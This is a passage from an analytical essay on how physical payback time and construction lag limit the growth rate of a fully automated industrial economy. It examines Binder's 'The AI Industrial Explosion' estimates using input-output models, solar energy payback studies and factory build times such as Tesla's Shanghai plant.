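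Pearce's method also exaggerates the problem, because it counts the energy for fuel and dismantling as if builders needed it up front. Reactors use fuel year by year, and a fast-growing industry will be many times larger by the time its first reactors need dismantling. Even a very fast build-up would deliver most of its energy to the rest of the economy if the payback time were near the low end of the range, but it would deliver none until growth slowed if the payback time were ten years.

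A country could still build reactors faster than this limit by using energy from coal or gas. During the build-up, though, it would burn more fossil fuel than the new reactors saved.

Kessides and Wade (2011), in *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, calculated how fast an energy system could grow if it reinvested 20% of its own output. They used a Japanese case study with old data, especially for wind, and meant the calculation only as an illustration. In it, a coal plant takes four years to license and build and has a payback time of 0.15 years, not counting the energy in the coal itself. A wind farm takes one year to build but has a payback time of 3.39 years. Coal capacity would double in 1.3 years and wind capacity in 28.5 years.

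The coal figure is somewhat too low because, in the model, a fixed fraction of unfinished plants opens each year, including some just started. If every plant takes the full four years, the growth equation gives a doubling time of about two years, which is still half the time it takes to build one plant.

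## How is physical payback time measured?

The simplest way to estimate payback time is to divide a sector's capital by its yearly output. A machine shop with ten machines that makes twenty a year takes half a year to make as many machines as it has. This estimate is too optimistic because the shop depends on other plants.

Suppose each machine contains ten tonnes of steel, so the shop needs 200 tonnes a year to make its 20 machines. If one machine in a steelworks makes 50 tonnes a year, the steelworks needs four machines to supply the shop. The two sectors together then have 14 machines and make 20 a year, so the payback time P is 14 / 20, or 0.7 years. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 1.4 of the 20 are replacements, and P rises to 14 / 18.6, or 0.75 years. The simple estimate, which counted only the shop's ten machines, was 0.5 years, a third too low.

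When capital and output are measured in dollars, their ratio also depends on prices. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the capital behind one AI server at $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. The server earns about $140,000 a year in rent, so the ratio is about three years, but this is only the time the owner would need to collect enough rent to buy the same capital again. If rents halved, the ratio would rise to six years, even though building a data centre would take the same goods as before.

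Official statistics also leave out some of the capital that industry uses. The American figures for private capital exclude public roads, water systems and publicly owned power companies. Binder adds these, which raises the total from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. The figures are also broken down into only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder has to give each of 398 sectors the ratio for its group.

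### Following the whole supply chain

An input-output table is an official account of what each industry buys from every other. Binder combines the 2017 American table with figures on how much capital each industry holds and how fast it wears out. In the fourth part of the series, Binder calculates a sector's payback time as the total amount of its output needed to raise its own capacity by one unit. For electricity, this includes the power used to run a solar panel factory, to make the glass the factory buys, to produce the sand for that glass, and so on. It also includes the power used to replace whatever wears out along the way.

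In matrix form, let A hold the inputs that each sector uses per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital per unit of yearly output. New capacity takes the capital goods in B. Making those goods takes inputs and replacements, which take further inputs and replacements, and the whole series adds up to

M = (I − A − D)⁻¹ B,

where I is the identity matrix. The sectors' payback times are the diagonal entries of M.

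For steel and machines, ignoring wear, the four entries are:

| New capacity | Steel it takes | Machines it takes |
|---|---|---|
| One more tonne of steel a year | 0.2 tonnes | 0.02 |
| One more machine a year | 5 tonnes | 0.5 |

Steel has a payback time of 0.2 years, because a machine containing 10 tonnes of steel makes 50 tonnes a year. Machines have a payback time of 0.5 years. Wear raises all four entries by about 7.5%.

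Each payback time leaves out the other sector's capital. The 0.2 years would be right for the whole economy if machine shops took no resources to build, and the half-year would be right if steelworks took none. The off-diagonal entries give the missing inputs, such as the five tonnes of steel that go into a larger machine shop.

### Why does each payback time cap growth?

Every sector faces the same kind of limit as a fast nuclear build-up. If steel output grows at a rate g and steel's physical payback time is P, building new steelworks uses a share gP of the steel. That share can't exceed 100%, so g can't exceed 1/P, which is 5 per year for steel and 2 per year for machines.

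The economy has to grow more slowly than either cap, because steelworks also supply the machine shops. Without wear, the whole economy has a payback time of 0.7 years and a maximum growth rate of 1.43 per year. At that rate, 29% of the steel goes into new steelworks and 71% into new machine shops. The two payback times add up to 0.7 years here only because machines are the only kind of capital.

In general, the maximum growth rate is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of M. If the sectors depend on one another, this rate is below every sector's cap, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem for matrices without negative entries. The theorem also implies that an incomplete table still gives a valid upper limit, because setting the unknown entries to zero can only raise the calculated growth rate. These caps ignore construction lag, which would lower them further.

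Binder calculates the payback times for an economy in which robots and computers do all the work, factories run around the clock, and there are no offices or other buildings that only human workers need. The electrified version replaces fossil fuels with electricity from large solar farms.

| Sector | P, current energy (years) | P, electrified (years) | Cap on g, current energy (per year) | Cap on g, electrified (per year) |
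|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 | 9.0 | 88.6 |
| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.566 | 12.3 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 0.053 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| Material handling equipment | 0.046 | 0.046 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 | 35.8 | 35.6 |

With current energy sources, even the lowest cap, 9.0 per year, is far above the whole economy's maximum growth rate of 1.15 per year. A steelworks can produce as much steel as was used to build it in 18 days, but it also needs machines, buildings and power, and the plants that make those need steel. Even if energy were free, the maximum would rise only to about 1.5 per year.

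Computing has the shortest payback time in the table, at ten days, although the ratio of capital to rent for a data centre was three years. The ten days count only the computing used to build a data centre, which is very little. The payback times are therefore useful as limits on growth, but they don't show how long each kind of plant takes to repay all its inputs.

In the electrified economy, electricity alone nearly determines the growth rate. At the maximum growth rate of 0.48 per year, expanding the power supply takes 0.48 × 1.57, or about 75%, of all the electricity.

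Today much of the energy that goes into steel, cement and glass comes from burning fuel, which the payback time for electricity doesn't count. After electrification, nearly all of that energy has to come from the panels. The payback time also leaves out the gas that a gas-fired power station burns. The rise from 0.08 to 1.57 years therefore doesn't mean that a solar farm takes nineteen times as much energy to build as a gas-fired power station.

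### Does the solar figure agree with energy payback studies?

Engineers have measured the energy payback time of solar panels directly, by adding up the energy used at each step of making and installing them. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a survey from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE, puts it at about one year, depending on location. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (Smith, Sekar and colleagues, 2024) found 0.6 years for a typical large solar farm in Kansas with imported panels. Its estimates for other sites and suppliers ranged from 0.5 years in Phoenix to 1.2 years in Seattle.

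These figures are lower than Binder's 1.57 years largely because they count energy differently. A power station that burns fuel turns only part of the fuel's energy, called primary energy, into electricity. Payback studies usually measure the energy that goes into a panel as primary energy, and credit the panel with the primary energy the local grid would have used to generate the same electricity. If the grid uses three units of primary energy for each unit of electricity, each unit the panel generates counts as three.

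Smith and colleagues' results for Kansas show how much the payback time depends on the kind of energy counted. The solar farm needs 0.07 units of primary energy for every unit of electricity it delivers over thirty years. Multiplying 0.07 by 30 gives 2.1 years of delivered electricity, so the same farm has a payback time of either 0.6 or 2.1 years. *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity*, from IEA PVPS, a solar research programme under the International Energy Agency, therefore recommends that analysts state which kind they count.

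Delivered electricity is the better measure of output for a self-reproducing industrial base, since panels that power a panel factory can't also save fuel somewhere else. But 2.1 years is probably too long, because it includes the fuel that power stations burn to supply today's panel factories. Factories that ran on solar power would not need that fuel. If panel makers used only electricity, from a grid as efficient as the one in Kansas, the conversion would cancel out and 0.6 years would be right. They also burn fuel directly, so the payback time should be between 0.6 and 2.1 years, depending on how much electricity it takes to replace that fuel.

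Binder's 1.57 years is within this range and close to the 1.7 to 2.0 years implied by figures for Central Europe in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026). Beck estimates that each kilowatt of panels in a large solar farm takes 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours to make and install, and produces 1.10 to 1.20 megawatt-hours a year. The payback time is the first figure divided by the second. Studies that count more of the supply chain typically find 3.5 to 4.0 megawatt-hours, or about three to three and a half years. Beck also divides primary energy by delivered electricity, so all these payback times are likely to be too high for an economy that runs on solar power.

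The agreement is reassuring because the methods are so different. Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what whole industries buy from one another. IEA PVPS's *Methodology Guidelines on Life Cycle Assessment of Photovoltaic* (2020) recommend adding up individual processes instead, and advise against relying on input-output tables until analysts have more confidence in them.

The same guidelines leave out batteries and backup power, which a factory running at night would need. Beck calculates how much these reduce the energy return, which is the electricity a system delivers over its life divided by the energy invested in it. A system with a return below 1 could never replace itself. For a mix of 80% wind and 20% solar, the return is between 10.7 and 16.0 without storage, between 7.1 and 12.5 with one hour of batteries, and between 0.7 and 2.3 with 24 hours.

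Beck's model is a set of benchmarks, and a real grid wouldn't necessarily rely on 24 hours of batteries. Storing energy as hydrogen gives a return of 3.4 to 7.7 in the same model. An industrial base could also run its most power-intensive plants only during the day, but those plants would take longer to pay back.

A smaller correction shortens the payback time. IEA PVPS assumes that panels lose output as they age, so their average output over thirty years is about a tenth below that of a new panel. In a fast-growing economy, most panels would be nearly new and would produce more than this average.

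### Working hours and wear

A machine that runs for twice as many hours makes twice as much, so it pays back in about half the time. It still needs the same inputs for each tonne of steel or metre of cable. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares four levels of utilisation. If labour is free and there are no construction lags, the growth rates imply these payback times for the whole industrial base:

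| Utilisation | P (years) |
|---|---|
| Current American operations | 1.64 |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 1.30 |
| Staff around the clock, with stops for maintenance and cooling | 1.18 |
| Every plant running 168 hours a week | 0.72 |

These figures still include offices and other capital for human workers. The last row is a theoretical limit, because furnaces need relining and cutting tools need changing even if robots do the work.

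Some sectors could gain much more than others from running their equipment for longer. Construction equipment runs about 40 hours a week, so in principle it could run four times as long, while utilities already run for the equivalent of about 140 hours. Solar farms can't generate power at night. If the factories that make the panels ran for longer, fewer factories would be needed, but each panel would still contain the same amount of glass and aluminium.

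Longer hours may also wear machines out faster. The payback times above assume that wear depends on age, so a lathe loses the same fraction of its value each year however much it runs. Binder estimates that if wear rose in proportion to output, the maximum growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with staff around the clock and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week. The payback times would then be at most about two and a half weeks longer.

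Wear probably depends on both age and use, since buildings and pipelines decay mostly with age and moving parts wear out with use. Official depreciation figures also include obsolescence, as when a firm scraps a working computer because a better one is available, so they overstate wear in a calculation that assumes technology stays the same.

Engineers can also trade durability for a shorter payback time. To sustain growth at a rate g with wear at a rate d, an industry has to make (g + d) times its capital each year. Suppose a redesigned machine takes 10% fewer goods to build but wears out sooner. If wear was originally 10% a year, the redesign helps only if wear stays below about 11.7% when the economy grows at 5% a year, or below about 22% when it grows at 100%. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats a 10% saving across all capital as probably conservative, but the best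 designs in its unrestricted calculation are implausibly flimsy, since structures such as foundations still have to carry their load.

### Who pays for the factory?

Energy payback studies often leave out the energy used to build the panel factory. IEA PVPS recommends including manufacturing equipment only "if data are available". The omission makes little difference if the factory lasts for decades and makes millions of panels, but it becomes serious when industry grows quickly.

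The solar panel in the earlier example takes 100 megajoules to make and generates that much energy in ten days. If its factory took a million megajoules to build and makes 100 panels a day for thirty years, it will make about 1.1 million panels, so building the factory adds less than one megajoule to the energy needed for each panel.

But if panel production grows by 1% a day, the industry also has to build 1% more factories every day. For each existing factory, that takes 10,000 megajoules a day, or 100 megajoules for each panel it makes. This doubles the energy cost of a panel and raises the payback time to 20 days. The long life of a factory doesn't prevent this, because most factories in a fast-growing industry are new and have not yet made many panels.

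Binder expresses this with a breakeven time, b, which is how long a factory has to run before the energy that has gone into its products equals the energy that went into building it. Here b is 100 days. If P₀ is the payback time with free factories, then

P = P₀ × (1 + gb).

The payback time and the growth rate now depend on each other. With no construction lag, g = 1/P, and the two equations give growth of 2.7% a day and a payback time of 37 days. Counting the factory makes the payback time nearly four times as long, even though each factory recovers the energy used to build it in little more than three months. When Binder applies the same correction to a future solar design, the maximum growth rate falls by almost half.

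The correction is smaller for today's industries because they could not grow nearly as fast. Binder estimates electricity breakeven times of 38 days for aluminium and 235 days for semiconductors. If the economy grew at 0.48 per year, new factories would add about 5% to the electricity needed to produce aluminium and 31% to that needed for semiconductors. At five times that growth rate, they would add 25% and 155%.

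The payback times for single sectors in Binder's table also leave out the growth of supplier sectors, but the maximum growth rates for the whole economy include it, because every sector has to expand at once. In the steel example, counting the machine shops' growth toward the steelworks' payback time raises it from 0.2 years to 0.7, the figure for the whole economy.

### Why saved wages give a different answer

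Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks only while labour costs $30 an hour. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that once robots and computers are plentiful, they could do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage. If competition pushed the price of labour down to that level, $2.40 an hour, the same robot would need about 17 months. A cheaper robot would take less time. Investors would keep buying robots as long as robots earned more than other machines, and each purchase would reduce that advantage, so only the first robots would pay for themselves in six weeks.

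The gap is even wider for servers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that one server could do the work of 130 people earning $70,000 a year, in which case its $425,000 of capital would pay for itself in about 17 days. At current server rents, it takes three years.

Physical payback time doesn't have this problem, even when statisticians record the underlying goods in dollars. If the price of steel doubles, the value of the steel a steelworks produces doubles, and so does the value of the steel in its machines, so the ratio stays the same. Binder finds that, for the same reason, valuing the American economy of 1963 in 1963 prices or 2017 prices gives the same maximum growth rate, provided the production methods don't change.

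### Counting the waiting twice

Measured capital can already include part of the cost of construction lag. An investor who pays for a factory two years before it opens has to finance it for those two years, and the financing cost becomes part of the factory's recorded value. In an example from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year lag at a 5% cost of capital adds about 10% to measured capital. A payback time calculated from that value is also about 10% too long, so using it in the growth equation with the full lag L counts some of the waiting twice.

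To correct for this, Binder subtracts the cost of capital, r, from the growth rate in the lag term:

gP × e^((g − r)L) = 1.

If the economy grew no faster than the cost of capital, the lag term would disappear, because the measured value would already include all the waiting.

Binder then ignores the correction because r is much smaller than g. With a measured payback time of one year, a lag of two years and r at 5%, the doubling time is 1.54 years with the correction and 1.63 years without it, a difference of about a month. With a lag of six months, the difference is about a week. Energy payback times need no such correction because energy accounting doesn't include interest.

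## Which delays count as construction lag?

A new factory goes through planning, permits, orders, foundations, machine installation and trial runs, and several of these stages can take a year or more. A delay counts toward the construction lag L only if goods that could have been useful elsewhere sit idle during it.

### From build time to average wait

If a plant takes B years to build and uses goods at a steady rate throughout, the goods wait an average of B/2 years before the plant is finished. Growth makes the effective lag slightly longer.

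To see why, consider the goods that builders use today. Some go into plants that will open tomorrow, and some into plants that will open up to B years from now. If the industry grows at a rate g, it will open e^(gτ) times as many plants a year in τ years' time as it does today, and all of them need their share of goods now. Compared with an industry that builds instantly, builders therefore need more goods by a factor equal to the average of e^(gτ) as τ runs from 0 to B:

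(1/B) × ∫₀ᴮ e^(gτ) dτ = (e^(gB) − 1)/(gB).

If all the goods went in L years before opening, the factor would be e^(gL). Setting the two equal gives the effective lag:

L = (1/g) × ln[(e^(gB) − 1)/(gB)].

| gB | Growth of the industry during one build | Cost factor | Effective lag (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Hardly any | 1.00 | 0.50B |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 1.72 | 0.54B |
| 3 | 20-fold | 6.36 | 0.62B |

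Half the build time is therefore a good approximation of the effective lag unless growth is extremely fast. With a two-year build and an economy that doubles every year, the lag is about 13.4 months instead of 12.

Real builders use goods at an uneven rate. The US Census Bureau asks owners how much work they complete each month. On private non-residential projects worth $100 million or more that finished in 2024 or 2025, spending rose slowly, peaked around the end of the first year and then tailed off. The average dollar was spent about 14 months after the start. The Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* puts the average length of these projects at 28.2 months, so the average wait from spending to completion was again about half the construction time. The wait may have been somewhat longer, because the spending profile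 gives most weight to the most expensive projects, which probably took longest.

These figures describe construction work. A factory also needs machines, which usually arrive near the end and in some industries make up most of the cost. Exyte, which builds chip factories, estimates that a large new one costs more than $20 billion, of which the building accounts for only $4–6 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest. Suppose a quarter of the goods go into the building evenly over two years, and the rest are machines that arrive evenly over the last six months. The average wait until the factory is finished is then 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 months.

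### Waiting after the goods have arrived

Construction lag also includes the time it takes to make the machines. If a toolmaker cuts steel in March for a machine that reaches the factory in June, nobody else can use that steel in the meantime, so those three months count. Transport, erection and the time concrete needs to harden count for the same reason.

Commissioning counts in full. By then nearly everything is in place, so a month of testing keeps the whole plant waiting for a month.

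After commissioning, output usually takes time to reach its normal level. If it rises in a straight line over ten months, the plant loses five months of normal output, as if it had opened at full output five months later. About half the ramp-up therefore counts as construction lag. This share falls slightly as growth speeds up, to 0.46 when the industry grows 2.7-fold during the ramp-up. A plant that scraps much of its early output also wastes materials, which increases the goods needed to get it working and so lengthens the payback time P.

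When growth is slow, the construction lag L for a single plant is roughly half the build time, plus all of the commissioning time, plus half the ramp-up time.

### Order queues

Suppose a factory finishes 100 power transformers a year, with 25 in production at any time and another 300 on its order book. A new customer waits more than three years for a transformer, but the copper in it spends only three months in production.

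When growth is steady, customers who expect a long queue order earlier, so the number of power stations opening each year grows just as fast whether the queue lasts three months or three years.

A queue that keeps getting longer is a sign of too little capacity. If customers order 150 transformers a year and the factory makes 100, the wait grows by six months every year. The economy then has too few transformer factories for its other plants, and new power stations can't open faster than transformers arrive. How long the shortage lasts depends on how quickly transformer factories can multiply. Adding the queue to L would wrongly make growth look permanently slow, when new factories can end the shortage.

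Some economists have nevertheless used order backlogs to measure how long capital takes to build. In *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) accept this measure for inventories, materials and small equipment but consider it inadequate for large structures.

### Permits

Builders get most permits before they commit any goods to a project. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* explains that a proposed chip factory in the United States has to pass extensive local, state and federal reviews before construction begins. These reviews can badly delay a particular factory, but the steel it would use remains available for other projects.

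Planning works the same way. *From Plans to Starts* (Brandsaas, Kurtzman and Nichols, 2025) tracked more than 20,000 American manufacturing projects from roughly when a company hires an architect. Weighted by value, about 75% of those that reached construction did so in less than a year.

Owners in a growing industry can allow for permit delays by applying early, which takes planning and paperwork but very little steel. If permits take two years and the industry doubles every year, owners need to apply for four times as many plants as they are starting now.

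Permits do slow growth if a finished plant has to wait for a permit, or if an owner can't apply to build a second plant until the first is running. They also slow growth if the agency can approve only a fixed number of plants each year. This limit is a shortage of capacity, like the transformer queue, but the agency may have less reason to expand than transformer manufacturers do.

### Tesla's Shanghai factory

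*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's Shanghai car factory, "built in 168 days", as an example of current best practice, and says most factories take one to two years. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019), these were working days, counted from permits to the electricity connection. At five working days a week, that is nearly eight months, and Tesla had not made any cars for customers by then.

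The full sequence took longer:

- **January 2019:** Tesla broke ground, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.
- **August 2019:** Inspectors approved the first phase of construction after seven months of work, with the assembly lines to follow, as Liao (2019), in *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase*, reported.
- **October 2019:** The grid company connected the factory, and Tesla began making trial cars.
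- **November 2019:** Tesla received its licence to produce and sell cars, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Secures Manufacturing License for Gigafactory 3* (2019).
- **Early January 2020:** Tesla (2020) had made just under 1,000 cars for customers and shown that it could make more than 3,000 a week, not counting the battery packs.
- **October 2020:** Tesla's *Q3 2020 Update* (2020) reported that the factory had reached its designed production rate. It had recently added a third shift and could make 250,000 cars a year.

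Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) says production began less than ten months after groundbreaking. To estimate L, suppose it began at ten months, half the goods went into the buildings evenly over the first seven months, and the other half were machines that arrived evenly over the next three. The goods then sat unused for an average of four months before production began. If output then rose steadily to the designed rate by month 20, the ramp-up adds five months, for a total of nine.

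The estimate would still be about nine months if the economy were doubling every year, because faster growth gives more weight to the early goods and less to the slow ramp-up.

Nine months may be too long, because the factory also expanded during 2020. At the start of that year its capacity was 150,000 cars a year, about 2,900 a week, a rate Tesla had already demonstrated. If the ramp-up ended then, it adds only one month, and L is about five months.

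Both figures are longer than the effective lag of about three months that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gets by halving a six-month build time. Halving is right for the building work, but the result leaves out the ramp-up.

Tesla has since built at this speed again. It started making a second model in Shanghai less than a year after breaking ground on an extension (Tesla, 2021). It began building a battery factory in the same district in May 2024 and started production there nine months later, on 11 February 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production*, 2025). The battery factory cost about $200 million. Construction alone takes more than two years on average for American factories that cost $100 million or more.

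### How long do other plants take?

Surveys of construction times use different start and end points. Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time*, collected newspaper and trade-journal reports about new plants. Fernandes and Rigato used a database that follows large Indian projects from their announcement. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, compared the dates of about 635 chip factories built on new sites around the world between 1990 and 2020.

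| Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plants of listed companies (Koeva Brooks) | Announcement | End of construction | About 2 years in most industries |
| 42,691 Indian projects of all kinds (Fernandes and Rigato) | Announcement | Completion | Median 2.5 years |
| American factories, $100 million or more (Census Bureau) | Start of construction | Completion | Average 27.7 months |
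| American factories, $10–100 million (Census Bureau) | Start of construction | Completion | Average 18.4 months |
| New fabs worldwide (VerWey) | Start of construction | First production | Average 682 days |

The two samples that start at announcement include planning time, most of which doesn't belong in L. In the Indian data, the median project spent about nine months between announcement and construction. None of the five figures includes the ramp-up.

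American factories have not become noticeably slower to build in recent years. Construction took an average of 11.3 months for factories of all sizes finished in 2024–25, and the Census Bureau found an average of 11.0 months for 2017–18. Both averages are short because most projects are small.

Koeva Brooks found that larger projects generally did not take longer, but they do in the newer data. In India, a project that costs 1% more takes about 0.18% longer, so one that costs ten times as much takes about 50% longer. The American figures show a similar pattern. If companies respond to faster growth by building larger plants, L may rise, though proportionally much less than plant size.

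In VerWey's data, chip factories took an average of 584 days to build in Japan, 620 in South Korea, 654 in Taiwan, 701 in China, 736 in the Americas and 781 in South-East Asia. The average for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

VerWey attributes the gap partly to American permits. But the measured time starts only when construction does, so permits can explain the gap only if they delay work that has already begun. An executive at Exyte, quoted by Semiconductor Digest, instead emphasises experience, saying that builders in Taiwan put up fabs so often that they can work from drawings with half the usual detail. Exyte estimates that fabs take 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, including permits and design, and describes a very large one in Taiwan that took about 20.

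Expanding an existing fab may not be much quicker than building a new one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade takes about two years.

There is less evidence on **power plants**. Fernandes and Rigato rank energy and mining projects as slower than factories and faster than transport. Kessides and Wade assume four years for a coal plant, but that includes licensing, so the lag should be well under two years unless commissioning is slow. Wind and solar farms can start generating from the first part of a site while crews finish the rest, which shortens L.

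### What could automation shorten?

The third part of Binder's series gives each kind of good its own lag and adds commissioning time for nineteen industries, mostly heavy ones such as metals, chemicals, cement, chips and electric power. Binder then estimates how far full automation could shorten each delay, assuming that permits take no time, prefabrication is extensive, robot crews work around the clock, and construction matches the fastest speeds demonstrated.

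| Delay | Length today | With full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Building a ship's hull | 12 months | Fastest demonstrated speed |
| Assembling an airframe | 9–12 months | Fastest demonstrated speed |
| Commissioning in heavy industry | Varies | About a third as long |
| Making advanced chips | 90 days | A third as long |
| Making most other manufactured goods | 1–3 weeks | A third as long |
| Making steel | 3 days | A third as long |
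| Harvesting and milling timber | 90 days | A fifth shorter |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | No change |
| Growing cell cultures for drugs | 30–60 days | No change |

Buildings matter most, because they make up a large share of capital and take longest to complete. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews could build factories in three to six months. But some steps take a minimum time for physical reasons, however fast the crews work. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and catalysts need conditioning before a chemical plant can run normally.

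One of the bolder assumptions is that the time to make a chip falls from 90 days to 30. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence, so this would require faster steps or less waiting between them. This waiting counts towards L, unlike time in an order queue, because the wafer is already in production. Spare machines would reduce the waiting, but the fab would then need more capital for the same output, so its payback time would rise.

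Binder also treats the time a new fab needs to reach normal yields as partly a physical limit. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by someone who works in the industry, expects AI to make fab planning and design about ten times faster and engineering work at least a hundred times faster. Faster design would let the first new fabs open sooner, but it would hardly change L, because most design happens before construction starts. Faster engineering could shorten L much more if it helped a new fab reach normal yields sooner, because $20 billion worth of buildings and machines is already in place during that delay.

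## What doubling time do the two give for a whole economy?

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated American economy using 2017 production methods would double about every 1.2 years. The estimate assumes that plants run around the clock and owners reinvest everything, and it allows for construction lags and costlier mining and energy. The growth equation gives the same result with a payback time P of 1.4 years and an average lag L of 0.3 years. These two numbers are harder to find for an economy than for one kind of plant, because an economy has hundreds of payback times and lags.

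### Von Neumann's maximum growth rate

An economy can grow at its fastest only when its sectors are the right sizes relative to one another. In the steel example, four machines work in steelworks for every ten in machine shops, and together they make 20 machines a year. If seven machines worked in each, the shops would make only 14 a year and leave 210 tonnes of steel unused. If only two worked in steelworks, the shops would have only enough steel to make ten machines a year.

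In the right mix, every sector grows at the same rate and nothing is left over. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find this mix and its growth rate, which is the fastest the economy can sustain. Every process in his model takes one period. A longer process becomes a chain of one-period processes, with the half-built plant as an intermediate product, so the model could already include construction lag.

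The data come from a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used input-output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and that his projection was within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

Leontief's tables give one recipe for each sector. With the matrices used earlier for payback time, where A holds inputs, D replacements and B capital per unit of yearly output, the fastest steady growth satisfies

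x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of every sector. Everything the economy makes becomes an input, a replacement or new capital.

### Giving each good its own lag

The goods that builders commit today go into plants that will open L years from now, when the economy will be e^(gL) times as large. The lagged version therefore multiplies the requirement for each capital good by e^(gL), using that good's own lag:

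x = Ax + Dx + gE(g)Bx.

E(g) is a diagonal matrix of these factors. For example, if the economy grows at 0.6 per year, a building with a one-year construction lag counts as 1.82 buildings.

The growth rate g now appears inside E as well, so a computer finds it by iteration. It starts with a guess for g, works out the factors, solves the equation with those factors fixed, and repeats with the new g until g stops changing.

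In 1978, the economist Leif Johansen analysed dynamic input-output models of this kind in which capital goods could differ in construction time and service life.

### What do the American data give?

Binder's calculation covers 398 sectors and adds two more, for robots and computing. Each original sector buys computing services for all the workers it replaces, and robot bodies for those who do physical work. A $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees, because it runs nearly all the time.

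The table shows how the maximum growth rate changes as the calculation includes more costs:

| Included in the calculation | g, current hours | g, around the clock | g, 168 hours a week | T, around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| + robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| + costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
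| + construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| + consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between round-the-clock working with normal stops and the theoretical limit of 168 hours a week.

Robots and computing add only about a month to the payback time of the whole economy, raising it from 1.18 to 1.27 years. If they cost ten times as much, they would add a year and lower the growth rate, before any lags, from 0.79 to 0.46. Binder's later article says that a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A tenfold error is possible, since plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude.

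### Does the simple equation agree with the full model?

Binder calculates the effect of lags by giving buildings and other structures one lag and all other capital another. These are the growth rates with round-the-clock operation, before the extra cost of mining and energy:

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
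| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The growth equation for a single kind of plant gives nearly the same growth rates as the full model. Without lags, g is 0.79, so the payback time P is 1/0.79, or 1.27 years. If structures take 0.5 years and equipment takes 0.1 years, the average lag L is 0.3 years. Solving gP × e^(gL) = 1 then gives a g of 0.65, compared with 0.66 in the full model. If structures take 2 years and equipment takes 0.5 years, it gives 0.45, compared with 0.46. The difference is at most 0.03 across the table.

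It is largest when only equipment has a lag, which suggests that equipment should count for more than half of the average. If every sector used the same mix of structures and equipment, the matrix equation would reduce to one with two terms. The values that fit the table best are roughly

g × (0.48 × e^(gLₛ) + 0.79 × e^(gLₑ)) = 1,

where Lₛ is the lag for structures and Lₑ the lag for equipment. This reproduces 18 of the 20 growth rates to two decimal places and misses the other two by 0.01. Structures therefore account for about 0.48 years of the payback time and equipment for about 0.79 years, although Binder describes their weights as roughly equal.

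The two-term equation also shows how iteration works. With lags of 0.5 years for structures and 0.1 years for equipment, the iteration starts from the growth rate without lags, 0.79. At that rate, the lags raise the requirement for structures by 48% and for equipment by 8%, so the payback time rises from 1.27 to 1.57 years and g falls to 0.64. The lags add less to the requirements when growth is slower, so the next round gives 0.67, and the one after that gives 0.66.

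The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces the two lags with separate lags for each sector. It also counts the time materials spend in production and transport before they reach a factory, which the first part leaves out. The result is 0.68. For lags of 0.5 and 0.1 years, the third part gives 0.63, while the first part gives 0.66. Neither difference would change the doubling time by more than about three weeks.

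Binder's final estimate of 0.59 assumes lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The average lag on large American projects today is about 14 months. With a lag of 14 months for structures, three months for equipment and the same allowance for mining and energy, the simple equation gives a doubling time of about 1.4 years instead of 1.2.

### Costlier mining and energy

Growth makes mining harder because companies use the best deposits first. If all mining, including oil and gas, needed twice as much capital for the same output, the growth rate without lags would fall from 0.79 to 0.70. If it needed ten times as much, the rate would fall to 0.32.

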